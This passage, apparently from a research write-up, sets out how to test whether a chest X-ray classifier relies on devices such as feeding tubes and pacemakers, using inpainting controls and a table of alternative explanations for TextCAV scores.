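If the X-rays with devices have clearly higher logits, the model may be responding to the devices or to something else about the patients who have them, who are often sicker. To tell which, we can paint out the tube and, as a control, paint out an empty strip instead. If the two edits have the same effect, the sentence describes a type of patient. That may matter just as much to a hospital, but it needs a different fix.

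Suppose instead that the logits hardly differ, while the tube sentence still scores high. Ordinary use of tubes as a shortcut is then unlikely, and the remaining explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Mapping error | The text vector points away from the vector made from labelled images |
| Leftover or poorly determined weights | The score changes when the model is retrained, but the response to real tubes doesn't |
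| Ambiguous wording | Other descriptions of the same tube rank much lower |
| Suppressor variable | The score stays high after retraining, even with a good concept vector |

Retraining requires the most compute of these tests, and its result is hard to interpret unless the analyst also measures how each new model responds to real tubes.

The evidence so far does not rule out most of these possibilities. Devices are easy to detect, since a separate classifier found them with an AUC of 0.92, and the planted bias showed that TextCAVs responds when a model relies on them heavily. Neither result shows whether the ordinary model relies on them at all. The 13 sentences may also have different causes. For example, the model could actually use feeding tubes, while a pacemaker sentence could be on the list because of a mapping error. An analyst should therefore test each common type of device separately,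 starting with those whose sentences rank highest.
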